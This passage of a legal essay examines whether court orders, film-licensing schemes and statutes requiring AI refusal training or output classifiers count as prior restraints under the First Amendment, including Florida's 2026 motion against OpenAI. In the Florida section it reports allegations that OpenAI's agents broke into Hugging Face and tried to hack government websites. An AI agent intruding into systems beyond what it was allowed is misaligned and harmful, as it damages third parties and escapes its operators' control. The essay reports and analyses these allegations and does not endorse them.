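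A court may also restrict speech because of the speakers' conduct rather than their message. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a Florida judge ordered anti-abortion protesters to stop blocking a clinic. When they continued, he ordered them to stay 36 feet from its entrances and driveway, to keep quiet during surgery, and to display no images that patients could see from inside. The Supreme Court upheld the 36-foot zone at the entrances and the noise limits, but struck down the ban on images and several other terms. It said the order was not a prior restraint, because the protesters could still deliver their message elsewhere and because the judge had responded to their earlier unlawful conduct. But it applied a slightly stricter test than it would have applied to a similar statute, requiring that a content-neutral injunction burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant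 government interest.

### Four questions for any restraint

No court has adopted a single checklist, but four questions explain most of these results:

1. Does the rule act before the speech?
2. Does an official decide on particular speech?
3. Has a court found that speech unlawful?
4. Is disobedience punished even if the speech was lawful?

The first question comes from the definition in *Alexander*, which every injunction against future speech meets. The second distinguishes the Pentagon Papers orders from a general law and from an order that regulates where people stand, like the one in *Madsen*. The third explains why *Near* and *Kingsley* came out differently. The fourth reflects *Walker*. A restraint is hardest to defend when the answer to the third question is no and the other answers are yes.

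| Case | Before the speech? | Official decides on particular speech? | Court has found it unlawful? | Disobedience punished even if lawful? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Near* | Yes | Partly: a named newspaper, but issues nobody had read | Only past issues | Yes | Struck down |
| *Kingsley Books* | Yes, for further sales | Yes | Yes, after a trial | Hardly arises | Upheld |
| *New York Times* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
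| *Progressive* | Yes | Yes | Only provisionally | Yes | Granted, then dropped |
| *Nebraska Press* | Yes | Yes, listed kinds of fact | No | Yes | Struck down |
| *Pittsburgh Press* | Yes | Yes, the headings | Yes | Not while the courts reviewed the order | Upheld |
| *Madsen* | Yes | Mostly no: place and noise | Only past conduct | Yes | Upheld in part |

*Near* complicates the second question. The judge had read nine past issues but none of the future ones he was suppressing, so he made no decision about any particular article in them. The Court thought this made the order worse. An official's failure to read the speech therefore helps the government only if the order also applies regardless of what the speech says.

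### Court orders against AI developers in 2026

A California judge has already restricted one person's use of a chatbot. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered the company to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May.

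The order changed little in practice, but it turned a company's choice into a state command. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) noted that OpenAI could cut the man off without raising a First Amendment problem, and that the woman's lawyers had not discussed whether a court could do the same to someone who uses ChatGPT to create speech. OpenAI did mention the issue at the hearing, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Kahn's order resembles the one in *Madsen* because it responded to alleged threats rather than to a topic. But it also stopped the man from using ChatGPT to draft a job application, and it was issued before any trial.

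#### Florida's motion

Florida's request would affect far more speech. The state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Florida circuit court on 1 June 2026. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a privacy group's summary, describes claims that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings. OpenAI moved the case to federal court. It argued that the case raised questions of federal law because the complaint referred to a federal statute on children's privacy, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a federal judge disagreed and returned the case to the state court in September.

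On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked that court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the trial. The main request is to stop OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails" (motion quoted in Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists the other requests: to keep minors off ChatGPT, to stop OpenAI from collecting young children's data without their parents' consent, and to stop it from misrepresenting the product's safety. Florida also objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language and to the way it prolongs conversations.

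The requested guardrails order would apply before the speech occurs, and earlier than any order in the cases above, because the model that would produce it would not yet exist. No court has found any of that speech unlawful, since a temporary injunction comes before trial. If OpenAI disobeyed, it could expect a Florida court to punish it even if the order later proved invalid. So the argument depends on the second question, whether an official would be deciding on particular speech.

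Florida has a good argument that nobody would review ChatGPT's answers in advance, because the third party would approve safeguards and would not read any answers. Much of the state's evidence also concerns conduct. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) describes a motion that cites a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attempts to hack US government websites. Breaking into a computer is not speech, and an order to control it would resemble the order in *Madsen*. Mark and Scher make another point in Florida's favour. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss with one another, but not a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, because weights instruct a machine and do not communicate ideas between people.

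The argument weakens if "guardrails" includes rules about what ChatGPT may tell its users. Florida complains in its lawsuit of medical advice and of conversations with children about suicide, so it probably wants such rules. The third party would then have to approve limits on content before OpenAI could build a new model. Florida also relies on public nuisance law, as Minnesota did in *Near*, but the nuisance label will not justify the order if its effect is to suppress lawful speech.

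Florida also points out in its motion that OpenAI and its employees have called for enforced slowdowns, and argues that they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". A company can give up its own rights by agreeing to a court order, but favouring regulation in general is not agreeing to this order. OpenAI's spokesman told Walker and Lotz that the company wanted policies for the whole industry and "not just one company". OpenAI also could not give up its users' right to receive information, if they have one.

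The amount of proof Florida needs depends on how the court classifies the order. In an ordinary nuisance case, a judge may act on a serious threat before anyone is hurt. Under Stewart's standard in the Pentagon Papers case, the state would have to show that grave harm was close to certain, and its evidence falls short. Florida says in its motion that only divine grace has kept an OpenAI agent from compromising a water supply or shutting down a power grid, thereby conceding that neither has happened. Walker and Lotz report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but that most of those examined so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The third part of the *Nebraska Press* test would also be a problem, because Florida's order would bind OpenAI and leave its competitors free to continue.

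Of the lesser requests, the one about safety claims is the strongest. Misleading advertising has no First Amendment protection, and in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976) the Supreme Court suggested that the rule against prior restraints might not apply to advertising at all. The request about first-person language is much weaker if outputs are speech, because a judge would be controlling the wording of many lawful sentences, before trial, based on the impression they give. The headings forbidden in *Pittsburgh Press* helped employers break the law, but a chatbot breaks no general law by saying "I".

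#### The advocacy groups' suit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits went further and asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report (Swenson, 2026), names the defendants as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems, and that the groups have had to divert money and staff to deal with the dangers.

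A complete freeze would apply regardless of content, which may not be true of Florida's guardrails. It would stop a model that writes only sonnets as well as one that explains nerve agents, and no official would decide what any model could say. But a freeze is harder to justify as a precise remedy. Under *Madsen*, a content-neutral injunction may burden no more speech than necessary, so a judge would have to explain why controls on hacking or other specific dangerous abilities would not be enough. The companies would argue that the order withholds an enormous amount of lawful speech to prevent some unlawful acts. The groups could answer that existing models would remain available, so users would lose only the improvements.

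The fourth question also has a different answer in California. Under *In re Berry*, a company that released a model despite the order could defend itself by proving the order unconstitutional. Few companies would risk this, since they would be punished for contempt if they were wrong, but the option makes the order a little more like a statute.

No ruling on either request was known as of early December 2026. Florida's motion was pending when the press covered it at the end of September, and on 18 November Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) described the nonprofits as still seeking a halt.

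### An order to install a filter

A court that thought a freeze excessive might instead order a developer to install a filter. Suppose a trial shows that a company's model gave several users working instructions for a nerve agent. The judge could forbid the company to provide such instructions again or order it to run an output classifier that blocks them. The orders have the same aim but differ in what violates them and in who decides which answers to suppress.

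If the judge forbids the instructions, the company disobeys only when its model gives them, and someone must then bring the answer to court for a judge to decide whether the order covered it. If the judge requires a classifier, the company disobeys by switching it off, even if every answer the model then gives is lawful. So the answer to the fourth question is plainly yes. The classifier may also block a lawful answer about pesticide poisoning, and no judge will review the block, because the company has no reason to bring it to court and the user may not know what the answer would have been.

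A filter order is less severe in other respects. It specifies exactly what the company must do, whereas the developer of an unpredictable model may be unable to obey an order never to release certain information. A company that ran the required classifier properly would not be in contempt if a dangerous answer slipped through. Its staff could also still write and speak about chemistry as they liked. In *Madsen*, the Court gave weight to whether other ways of speaking remained available, though the order in that case had not singled out a subject.

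Whether a court could order a filter would depend largely on how closely the filter followed what the court had judged. For category (b) of the sample statute, sexual images of real people made without their consent, a judge could examine particular images at trial, find them unlawful and order the company to block those images and close copies. That would be much like *Kingsley Books*. A classifier for weapons instructions has to recognise new answers, so the court would be restraining future speech because of past speech, as in *Near*. The government would probably need the kind of evidence that persuaded the judge in *Progressive*. A filter for "harmful misinformation" would fail, since a court could not first find the whole category unlawful. A filter that stopped an AI agent from sending stolen passwords to a bank's server would raise hardly any of these problems, because it would block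 an intrusion without withholding anything from a reader.

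## What did the film censorship cases allow?

For much of the twentieth century, several American states and many cities barred cinemas from showing a film until an official had examined it. The Supreme Court never outlawed the practice entirely. In 1915 it treated film as a business with no claim to free speech. By 1968 it allowed censorship only if officials applied precise standards, acted quickly and proved their case to a judge. Film boards reviewed nearly every film, whether or not anyone had complained, unlike courts that issue injunctions. An agency that had to approve every AI model before release would resemble film boards in that respect.

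### How a film board worked

In Ohio, a distributor had to show each film to a board of censors and pay a fee before delivering it to a cinema. The board could approve only films that it judged to be "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character", according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). The board stamped the films it approved, and the law penalized each showing of an unapproved one.

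Other states had similar systems. According to the Maryland State Archives' *Maryland Manual*, Maryland created its board in 1916, and the governor appointed its three members for three-year terms. The board examined every film except newsreels. New York reviewed films from 1921 to 1965 and kept a file on each. The state archives' catalogue, *New York State Motion Picture Division License Application Case Files A1418*, counts about 73,000 files. A typical file holds the application, script, examiner's report, licence and receipts for official seals, plus an amended transcript if the film changed during review.

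Boards cut films far more often than they banned them. According to the Zinn Education Project, Virginia's censors reviewed more than 52,000 films between 1922 and 1966. They ordered changes to more than 2,000 and rejected 157, though they later approved 38 of those. They intervened in about one film in 25. That figure probably understates their influence, since a studio that knew the rules could remove a scene before submitting the film.

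Censorship went well beyond obscenity, and Chief Justice Earl Warren collected examples in a 1961 U.S. Supreme Court dissent. Chicago's censors had banned newsreels of the city's own police shooting at pickets during a labour dispute. Before the Second World War, they refused licences to several films critical of Nazi Germany. They also objected to the words "rape" and "contraceptive" in *Anatomy of a Murder* and removed a scene of a buffalo giving birth from a Walt Disney nature film.

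### From a business to a form of speech

In *Mutual Film*, a distributor challenged Ohio's law under the state constitution's free speech guarantee. The Supreme Court had not yet applied the First Amendment to the states. Justice Joseph McKenna, writing for the Court, accepted that films might convey thought, but said the same was true of the circus. He called film exhibition "a business pure and simple". He also thought films especially capable of evil, because they were so attractive and drew mixed audiences of men, women and children. The distributor complained that words such as "moral" and "harmless" left everything to the censors' taste. McKenna replied that such words get their precision from common sense and experience.

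The Court abandoned this reasoning in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). New York had licensed *The Miracle*, a short Italian film, in November 1950, and a Manhattan cinema showed it for about eight weeks as part of a trilogy. The Board of Regents, which ran the state's education department, received hundreds of letters and telegrams attacking or defending the film. Three regents watched it and reported that there were grounds for calling it "sacrilegious". After a hearing, the full board agreed and had the licence withdrawn.

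By then the First Amendment bound the states, and Justice Tom Clark held that it protected films. He answered both of McKenna's arguments. Books and newspapers are also sold for profit, and they are still protected. If films had a greater capacity for evil, that might affect how much control a state could exercise, but it could not justify almost unlimited censorship. Much the same answers apply to regulators' arguments that a chatbot is a product or is too dangerous to count as speech.

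Clark also objected to the standard because a censor looking for sacrilege would be "adrift upon a boundless sea" of conflicting religious views and would tend to follow the loudest and most powerful believers. But he left open whether a state could license films under a clearly drawn law against obscenity. Film Daily (1945) listed Ohio's standard, unchanged, thirty years after *Mutual Film*. The Court struck down that wording, which McKenna had found clear enough, in *Superior Films v. Department of Education* (1954).

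### *Times Film* and the duty to submit

In Chicago, the police commissioner examined each film before granting a permit. A distributor could appeal to the mayor, whose decision was final. The company in *Times Film Corp. v. City of Chicago* (1961) applied to show *Don Juan* and paid the fee, but refused to hand over the film. The city denied the permit for that reason alone. The company sued and gave the courts no evidence of what the film contained. It argued that a city could never require submission, even if the film was the worst kind of pornography or an incitement to riot, and could only prosecute after the showing.

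Five justices rejected that argument. Clark, again writing for the Court, reasoned that the protection against prior restraint had never been absolute and that obscenity was one of the exceptions the Court had listed in *Near*. A duty to submit a film was therefore not automatically void. He did not address whether Chicago's standards or procedures were valid, because the company had not challenged them, and he limited the ruling to motion pictures.

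Warren and three other justices thought Clark had answered the wrong question. For Warren, the question was whether a city could make every exhibitor submit every film to an official who acted as both prosecutor and judge, with no jury and usually no evidence. The restraint in *Near* was unconstitutional even though a court had imposed it on a single publisher after nine offensive issues, while Chicago restrained every exhibitor before any of them had done anything wrong. Warren also warned that the majority's reasoning would not stop a city from censoring newspapers, books or speeches in the same way.

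### *Freedman* and its safeguards

Felix Bilgrey, the lawyer who had argued for Times Film, made a narrower argument four years later in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). His client, Ronald Freedman, had shown *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to Maryland's board. The state conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but a court convicted Freedman anyway because showing any unlicensed film was a crime. Before the U.S. Supreme Court, Bilgrey accepted that a state could require exhibitors to submit films but argued that Maryland's procedure made the requirement unconstitutional.

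The Supreme Court held that a person prosecuted for not having a licence may challenge the whole licensing system, even if he would have received a licence by applying. It rejected the Maryland courts' view that Freedman could not challenge the later stages of a procedure he had never entered. A licensing law is therefore easier to challenge than an injunction like the one in *Walker*.

Under Maryland's procedure, an exhibitor submitted a film to the board, which could take as long as it liked to decide. If the board refused a licence or demanded cuts, the exhibitor could ask for a second examination by two or more members. If they also refused, he could appeal to a Baltimore court and then to the state's highest court. In the only reported case that gave dates, the first court took four months to rule and the appeal succeeded after six. The film stayed off the screen throughout. Maryland's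 highest court had overturned the board's refusal in every reported case, so the board had repeatedly kept lawful films from the public while their owners litigated.

Justice William Brennan, who had joined Warren's dissent in *Times Film*, wrote for the Court. He left that case in place but held that a state could require films to be submitted for review only with safeguards against the dangers of censorship.

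The first safeguard requires the censor to go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. In Maryland the exhibitor had to start the case and persuade the judge, and Brennan thought few would bother. A cinema owner has little at stake in any one film. Only four states and a handful of cities still had active censorship laws, so a distributor could avoid the trouble by showing the film elsewhere. If nobody sues, the board's opinion becomes final, and Brennan did not trust a board to be as sensitive to free expression as an independent court, because "the censor's business is to censor".

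The second safeguard limits delay. Within a brief period set by statute or binding court interpretation, the censor must either license the film or ask a judge to stop it. The state may block the film while the judge considers the case, but only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.

The third is a prompt final decision by a court. Brennan reasoned that even a temporary refusal discourages an exhibitor, because it signals that officials think the film unlawful. Only a judge who has heard both sides can impose a lasting ban. He offered the fast New York procedure from *Kingsley Books* as a model. He also suggested that states could let distributors submit films early enough to resolve any dispute before the planned opening.

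Brennan set no exact time limits, but the Court gave some idea of them in later cases. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), it struck down a revised Chicago procedure that allowed 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), it upheld a customs law on obscene imports by interpreting it to require the government to start a case within 14 days and the trial court to decide it within the next 60.

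Justices William Douglas and Hugo Black agreed that Freedman should win but would have struck down all film censorship, however fast the procedure. Douglas pointed out that the Chicago system upheld in *Times Film* had none of the new safeguards and could no longer survive. *Times Film* still allowed a requirement to submit films before showing them, but hardly any existing board could enforce one.

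New York stopped reviewing films in 1965, the year of *Freedman*, and Virginia stopped in 1966. Maryland rewrote its statute and kept reviewing films. According to Maryland 400's *Maryland Board of Censors goes out of business*, the state's board closed in 1981, when the legislature decided that three censors were not worth $100,000 a year. A state could therefore run a film board for more than fifteen years after *Freedman* if it followed the required procedure.

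### Good procedure, vague standards

Dallas tried to comply in its 1965 ordinance, which classified films as suitable or unsuitable for children under 16 but did not ban them. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968) describes the ordinance's strict timetable. An exhibitor proposed a rating, which took effect if the board did nothing for five days. If the board doubted the rating, it had to watch the film and decide within two days of the screening. If the exhibitor rejected the board's decision, the board had three days to seek an injunction, and a hearing had to follow within five more. If the court did not grant the injunction within ten days of the exhibitor's objection, the board's rating lapsed.

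The Court found that this procedure satisfied *Freedman*. In this case, a trial judge had ruled nine days after the board's decision. But eight of the nine justices struck the ordinance down because its standards were too vague. The board could restrict a film if it judged that the film's portrayal of "sexual promiscuity" was likely to encourage delinquency. A film met that test if it might give young people the impression that such conduct was acceptable or "commonly accepted".

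The handling of the comedy *Viva Maria* showed how little these words constrained the board or the trial judge. Five members of the board watched the film, but eight voted to restrict it, and the board gave no reasons. Two members told the judge that several scenes departed from "acceptable and approved behavior", but conceded that the promiscuity was implied and partly in the viewer's imagination. The judge said that "two or three features" looked unsuitable to him, and refused to make findings because he was too busy.

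Justice Thurgood Marshall concluded that a quick hearing cannot cure a vague standard, because the judge has no more guidance than the censor. He found the Dallas standard too vague even though the city was only classifying films and meant to protect children. If many cities passed such laws, a film-maker who could not tell what they prohibited might make only harmless films to avoid losing the young audience. On the same day, in *Ginsberg v. New York*, the Court upheld a law against selling minors material "harmful to minors". Marshall explained that New York had defined the phrase specifically, using the Court's own tests for obscenity. The phrase "harmful misinformation" in category (c) of the sample statute has no such definition.

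### Permits for newsracks, adult shops and parks

Many licensing laws affect speech without requiring an official to judge a particular work. From the 1980s, the Court had to decide how much of *Freedman* applied to them.

*City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988) tightened the rule on standards. Lakewood, a suburb of Cleveland, let its mayor grant or refuse annual permits for newspaper vending boxes on public property, and add any terms the mayor considered "necessary and reasonable". By four votes to three, the Court held that a newspaper could challenge this power without first applying for a permit. Brennan reasoned that a paper that depended on its boxes might hesitate to criticise the mayor before its permit was renewed. Without standards, a court would also struggle to tell whether a refusal was based on safety or on the paper's politics. He limited the rule to licences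 closely connected with expression, which excluded ordinary building permits.

In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), the Court relaxed some of the safeguards for licences that do not depend on content. Dallas required sexually oriented businesses to obtain a licence from the police chief, who had 30 days to act. But he could not issue one until inspectors had approved the premises, and the inspectors had no deadline. Six justices found the delay unconstitutional. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three of them, insisted on a time limit and the possibility of prompt court review. She would not have made the city go to court or prove its case, because the police chief was not judging any film or book and a business that needed the licence to survive had every reason to sue. The other three, led by Brennan, would have required all the *Freedman* safeguards.

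The Court went further in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people. Officials had up to 28 days to decide and could refuse on any of 13 grounds, such as an unpaid bill for earlier damage or a clash with another booking. Campaigners for legal marijuana, who had received some permits but been denied others, argued that the city should have to go to court whenever it refused a permit.

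Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, held that *Freedman* did not apply. None of the 13 grounds for refusing a permit concerned what a speaker might say, and picnickers and football players needed permits too. The city still had to give officials adequate standards and allow effective court review, since an official with too much discretion could favour speakers he liked. Chicago's rules met both requirements.

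One of Chicago's grounds for refusing a permit was unreasonable danger to health or safety, but the danger had to come from the event itself, such as a crowd too large for the site. If a city refused a permit because listeners might learn something dangerous, its decision would depend on the content of the speech, so it could not rely on *Thomas* to avoid *Freedman*, even if it called the ground "safety."

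In *Thomas*, the Court left open whether "prompt judicial review" means a prompt ruling or merely a prompt chance to sue. It required a prompt ruling in *City of Littleton v. Z.J. Gifts D-4* (2004), an adult bookshop's challenge to a Colorado city's licensing law. But the city did not need a special timetable like the one for film censorship, because it used objective criteria, such as the applicant's age and the site's zoning. Colorado's ordinary court procedures were adequate as long as judges used them without undue delay.

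### A checklist for advance review

Mark and Scher reduce the requirements to four: clear standards, a prompt decision, available judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Merely making judicial review available is not enough for a system that judges content. Maryland's exhibitors could go to court, but the Court in *Freedman* still rejected the procedure because they had to start the case themselves and could wait months for a ruling. Mark and Scher also write that a content-neutral scheme needs no procedural safeguards. This slightly overstates *Thomas*, because such a scheme still needs standards and effective court review.

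The requirements vary with what the official decides:

| Requirement | Official judges content (*Freedman*, *Interstate Circuit*) | Speech business needs a licence on neutral grounds (*FW/PBS*, *Littleton*) | Content-neutral permit for a public place (*Thomas*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that limit discretion | Yes, and precise | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed deadline for the official | Yes, and brief | Yes, within a reasonable time | Not under *Freedman* |
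| Official must go to court to refuse | Yes | No, in O'Connor's view | No |
| Official must prove the speech unprotected | Yes | No, in O'Connor's view | No |
| Court decision | Prompt, on a special timetable if ordinary procedure is slow | Prompt, under ordinary procedure | Effective review, with no set timetable |

A system that meets every requirement in the first column may permanently block only unprotected speech, because the official has to prove that the speech is unprotected. For example, a board that follows all the required procedures could ban an obscene image, but it could not ban a false opinion about vaccines merely because it is false.

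The Court may also be unwilling to let a government extend such a system to a new medium. In both *Times Film* and *Freedman*, it relied on the idea that films differ from other kinds of expression. When it applied the safeguards to live theatre in *Southeastern Promotions v. Conrad* (1975), it did so to strike down Chattanooga officials' refusal to let a promoter stage the musical *Hair*. It has never upheld a general duty on publishers to submit books or newspapers to a censor. The nearest it has come is *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which it enforced an agreement that a former CIA officer had signed as a condition of his job, promising to let the agency review his writings before publication.

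## Are required refusal training and output classifiers prior restraints?

The answer depends mostly on who decides what to block. A court would probably not find a prior restraint if a legislature writes a general rule and leaves developers to apply it, as in clauses 1 and 2 of the sample statute. It probably would if an official picks the answers to suppress, or if the government supplies the software that does so. The closest rulings concern library computers, internet providers and social media. In several of them, judges struck down or blocked a filter without needing to decide whether it was a prior restraint.

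### The four questions applied

Three of the four questions from the injunction cases are easy to answer for clause 2. The classifier acts before the user reads anything, and no court has found the blocked answer unlawful. As with a court-ordered filter, a developer that switches the classifier off breaks the law even if the model then produces only harmless answers. The fourth question, whether an official decides on particular speech, is harder because a program checks every answer individually but no official sees any of them.

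Punishment under clause 2 would also be less rigid than punishment for breaking an injunction, because a developer prosecuted for leaving the classifier off could argue in its defence that the statute is unconstitutional. The marchers in *Walker* could not raise that defence against the court order they had broken. The same four answers apply to clause 1, on refusal training.

### The case for calling clause 2 a prior restraint

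Most of Emerson's reasons for fearing censors apply to a classifier, which checks every answer and withholds those it rejects, with no jury and out of public view. A classifier lacks a human censor's professional interest in finding something objectionable, but its developer may have a similar incentive. A developer that is penalized for each dangerous answer the classifier misses, but not for each lawful answer it blocks, has good reason to make it block too much.

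An ordinary criminal statute also leaves the speaker a choice. A poet who thinks a law against threats doesn't cover her poem can publish it and, if prosecuted, defend it before a jury. Under clause 2, nobody makes that choice about any particular answer. The developer decides once, when it installs the classifier, which then blocks doubtful answers along with clearly prohibited ones. Each use of the classifier is the kind of advance judgment that Blasi objected to in licences and injunctions, based on criteria the state chose.

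The Supreme Court once treated a general statute as something close to a prior restraint. In *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995), it struck down a ban on paying federal employees for speeches and articles, as the ban applied to rank-and-file staff. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that the government needed a stronger justification for the ban than for disciplining an employee over something already said, because the ban discouraged speech before it happened. But the case concerned the government as an employer, and the Court did not hold that the ban was a prior restraint.

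### The case against

A statute that binds every developer is not an administrative or judicial order, so, like a law against threats, it falls outside the definition of prior restraint in *Alexander*. Clauses 1 and 2 also don't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. A developer can release one with whatever safeguards it considers adequate, or with none, and defend itself if the state brings a case.

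*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) supports this view. The law in that case required cable operators either to block sexually explicit channels completely or to show them only between 10 pm and 6 am. As in clause 2, the legislature chose which content to restrict, private companies ran the equipment, and no court had found the blocked programmes unlawful. The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny, without relying on prior restraint law, and struck the law down because operators could instead have blocked the channels only in homes that asked.

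Judges who think some filters are necessary may also hesitate to call clause 2 a prior restraint. If it were a content-based prior restraint, *Freedman* would require the state to go to court promptly over each blocked answer and prove it unprotected. A film board could do that for the few films it rejected, but a classifier on a popular chatbot could block thousands of answers a day, and no court system could hear them all. Courts would therefore probably strike down clause 2, even as applied to nerve agents, whereas strict scrutiny would at least let the state argue that the danger justified the filter.

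### What courts have said about filters

#### Library computers

One federal trial judge has held squarely that an internet filter was a prior restraint. In October 1997 the library board of Loudoun County, Virginia, decided to block obscenity, child pornography and material harmful to juveniles on all its computers, for adults as well as children. It bought a program called X-Stop, which blocked about 80,000 sites. Library staff had reviewed fewer than 200 of them. X-Stop's maker refused to tell the library how it chose sites, and it did not try to apply a legal definition of obscenity. The blocked sites included a safer-sex page and a page of books for gay and lesbian teenagers.

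In *Mainstream Loudoun v. Bd. of Trustees of Loudoun* (1998), Judge Leonie Brinkema held that the library's blocking policy failed strict scrutiny and was also an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it had neither adequate standards nor the *Freedman* safeguards. Patrons could ask a librarian in writing to unblock a site. The library had granted all eleven requests, but it had no deadline for deciding them and did not tell patrons the outcome, and at least one patron found the procedure too intimidating to use. The library argued that residents could read whatever they liked at home. Brinkema rejected this argument, citing the *Hair* case, in which one theatre's refusal to host the musical was enough to be a prior restraint.

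Two parts of her reasoning bear on AI. She held that a public body cannot avoid its constitutional duties by contracting out its decisions to a private company, so the library could not defend its filter by saying that no official made the individual blocking decisions. But she contrasted the library's policy with the Communications Decency Act, a federal law against sending indecent material to minors online. In her view, that law was not a prior restraint because its penalties came only after a court had ruled on the material. Clause 2 stops text before any ruling, as the library did, but it regulates private companies, and as with the Act, the state must go to court to punish those that disobey.

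The Supreme Court was more accepting of library filters in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). The Children's Internet Protection Act required public libraries that accepted federal money for internet access to block obscene images and child pornography, as well as images harmful to minors when a minor was using the computer. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania had struck the law down. In its brief to the Supreme Court, the ACLU argued that the law imposed a prior restraint and that letting librarians disable the filter did not fix the law's defects.

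The Court upheld the law by six votes to three, without a majority opinion. Rehnquist, writing for four justices, treated filtering as a way of choosing a collection. He reasoned that most libraries exclude pornography from their shelves, and nobody asks a court to examine those decisions strictly. A filter would block some lawful sites by mistake, but an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a site or switch the filter off. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who cast one of the other two votes to uphold the law, relied on that option. Stevens dissented, predicting a significant prior restraint on what adults could read. He compared filtering to keeping part of a library's collection in unmarked, locked rooms, because readers cannot tell what a filter has blocked.

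The library law was tolerable because a library could refuse the federal money and an adult could have the filter turned off, but clause 2 of the sample statute binds every developer and gives users no way around the classifier. Rehnquist's comparison also weighs against the statute, because if filtering is a way of choosing a collection, a developer that writes its own rules for a model is making that choice, and clause 2 replaces it with the state's.

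#### Internet providers

A 2002 Pennsylvania law required private internet providers to block access to child pornography within five business days of a notice from the state's attorney general. Officials examined each site before sending a notice. But most providers could block only a whole IP address or domain name, which many unrelated sites might share. In blocking fewer than 400 sites, they cut off more than 1,190,000 others. One notice led Verizon to block hundreds of thousands of sites on a Spanish hosting service, including a geological survey's.

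Judge Jan DuBois struck the law down in *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004). He called the notices administrative prior restraints because officials were taking material out of circulation before a court had heard both sides. He acknowledged that they were not prior restraints in the traditional sense, since the material was already online. The statute did allow the state to seek a court order, but the judge issuing it heard only from the state and needed only probable cause. The blocks also applied to an address regardless of what later appeared there. The plaintiffs demonstrated this by buying the address of an alleged child pornography site and turning it into a page about their lawsuit. DuBois thought these blocks resembled the ban on future issues in *Near*.

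DuBois rejected two arguments that a government might use to defend clause 2. Pennsylvania blamed the overblocking on the providers, who had chosen their own methods. Relying on *Playboy*, DuBois held that a law burdens speech if most companies reasonably comply in a way that blocks lawful speech. Pennsylvania also pointed out that a provider would get a full criminal trial before any conviction. DuBois replied that the relevant time is when the speech disappears, which was long before a trial. Providers had little reason to risk prosecution for a stranger's website. Only WorldCom resisted the notices, and it complied promptly once the state obtained a court order.

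The same reply weakens the argument that a developer may release its model first and defend itself later. The right to a trial belongs to the developer, which may never use it, and a trial years later would not help a user who needed the answer today. Still, *Pappert* does not show that clause 2 is a prior restraint, because Pennsylvania's officials had picked out each site. DuBois relied heavily on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a state commission had sent booksellers letters about particular books. Much of his prior restraint reasoning depended on Pennsylvania's notices. His finding about overblocking did not, but he used it to show that the law failed intermediate scrutiny.

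#### Social media in Texas

Texas's HB 18 is a closer match for clause 2 because it does not rely on notices. It requires social media companies to prevent users they know are minors from seeing sexual material that Texas law defines as harmful to minors, along with content that promotes, glorifies or facilitates suicide, eating disorders, substance abuse, bullying and other dangers. The companies must keep a list of material to block and use filtering technology to enforce it. On 30 August 2024, shortly before the law took effect, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas granted two trade associations an injunction against the filtering duty.

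The two associations, CCIA and NetChoice (2025), called the duty a prior restraint in their brief on appeal. FIRE's *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2025), a brief for a student group and other users who had sued separately, makes the same argument. But the injunction did not depend on that argument. Judge Dana Douglas of the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi summarizes the trial court's 2024 order as holding that the filtering duty failed strict scrutiny, was too vague, and conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that generally prevents courts from treating websites as the publishers of other people's content.

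Douglas upheld the injunction on 24 July 2026 in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026). Writing for two of the three judges, she relied on Section 230 alone and did not reach the First Amendment. An AI developer might not be able to rely on Section 230, because it covers information that someone else provides, and a chatbot generates its own answers. Section 230 also would not stop Congress from passing the sample statute as a later federal law. A court reviewing clause 2 may therefore have to decide the First Amendment question.

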